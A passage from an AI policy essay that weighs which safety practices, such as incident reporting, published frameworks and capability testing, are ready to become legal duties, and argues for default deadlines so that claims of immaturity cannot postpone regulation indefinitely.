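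| **Ready for law?** | Yes | Yes, including incidents during testing | Yes for procedure, later for adequacy | Yes for testing and basic biological safeguards, not for most fixed thresholds | Yes for a tested emergency stop, only with strict limits for official orders |

Reporting has the strongest case for becoming a legal requirement, because it requires little of companies and they have a clear reason to keep quiet when nobody else knows what happened. Publishing a framework is just as ready for law, but it does less to reduce risk unless somebody checks whether the company follows it. Capability tests tied to safeguards are the hardest case, because they need a law most but their thresholds are the least settled.

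### Can a readiness test always justify delay?

A company that dislikes a law can always say that the practice behind it needs more work. Developers can also keep a practice immature by refusing to agree on a common method or to let outsiders try one. As Britain's 2024 conditions show, a government can easily postpone a law when nobody has defined what would be enough. Delay is also risky because, as Wildeford warns, a dangerous AI system might not give early signs of failure, as a dam does when it cracks.

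The immaturity of a safety practice is usually a reason to choose a milder legal duty rather than none. If nobody can yet judge whether safeguards are adequate, a legislature can still require companies to test them and publish the results.

People who want to wait should also have to say how much evidence would satisfy them. In the earlier example, a duty with a possible benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 1 needed only a 9% chance of working to be worth imposing. Someone who still opposed it at 50% would have to believe the possible loss was at least 10. Others could examine that claim, whereas a general complaint that the science is young gives them nothing specific to check.

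A legislature can make endless delay harder by setting a date when a requirement takes effect by default. For example, it could require audits of whether safeguards are adequate from 2029 unless an expert body independent of the developers found that no sound method existed. In that case, the body would have to publish its reasons, and a new deadline would follow. This approach is sensible for audits because a mistake would be fairly easy to correct. Applying it to a general power to block models would be reckless, since a bad test could do great damage and further delay might be justified.
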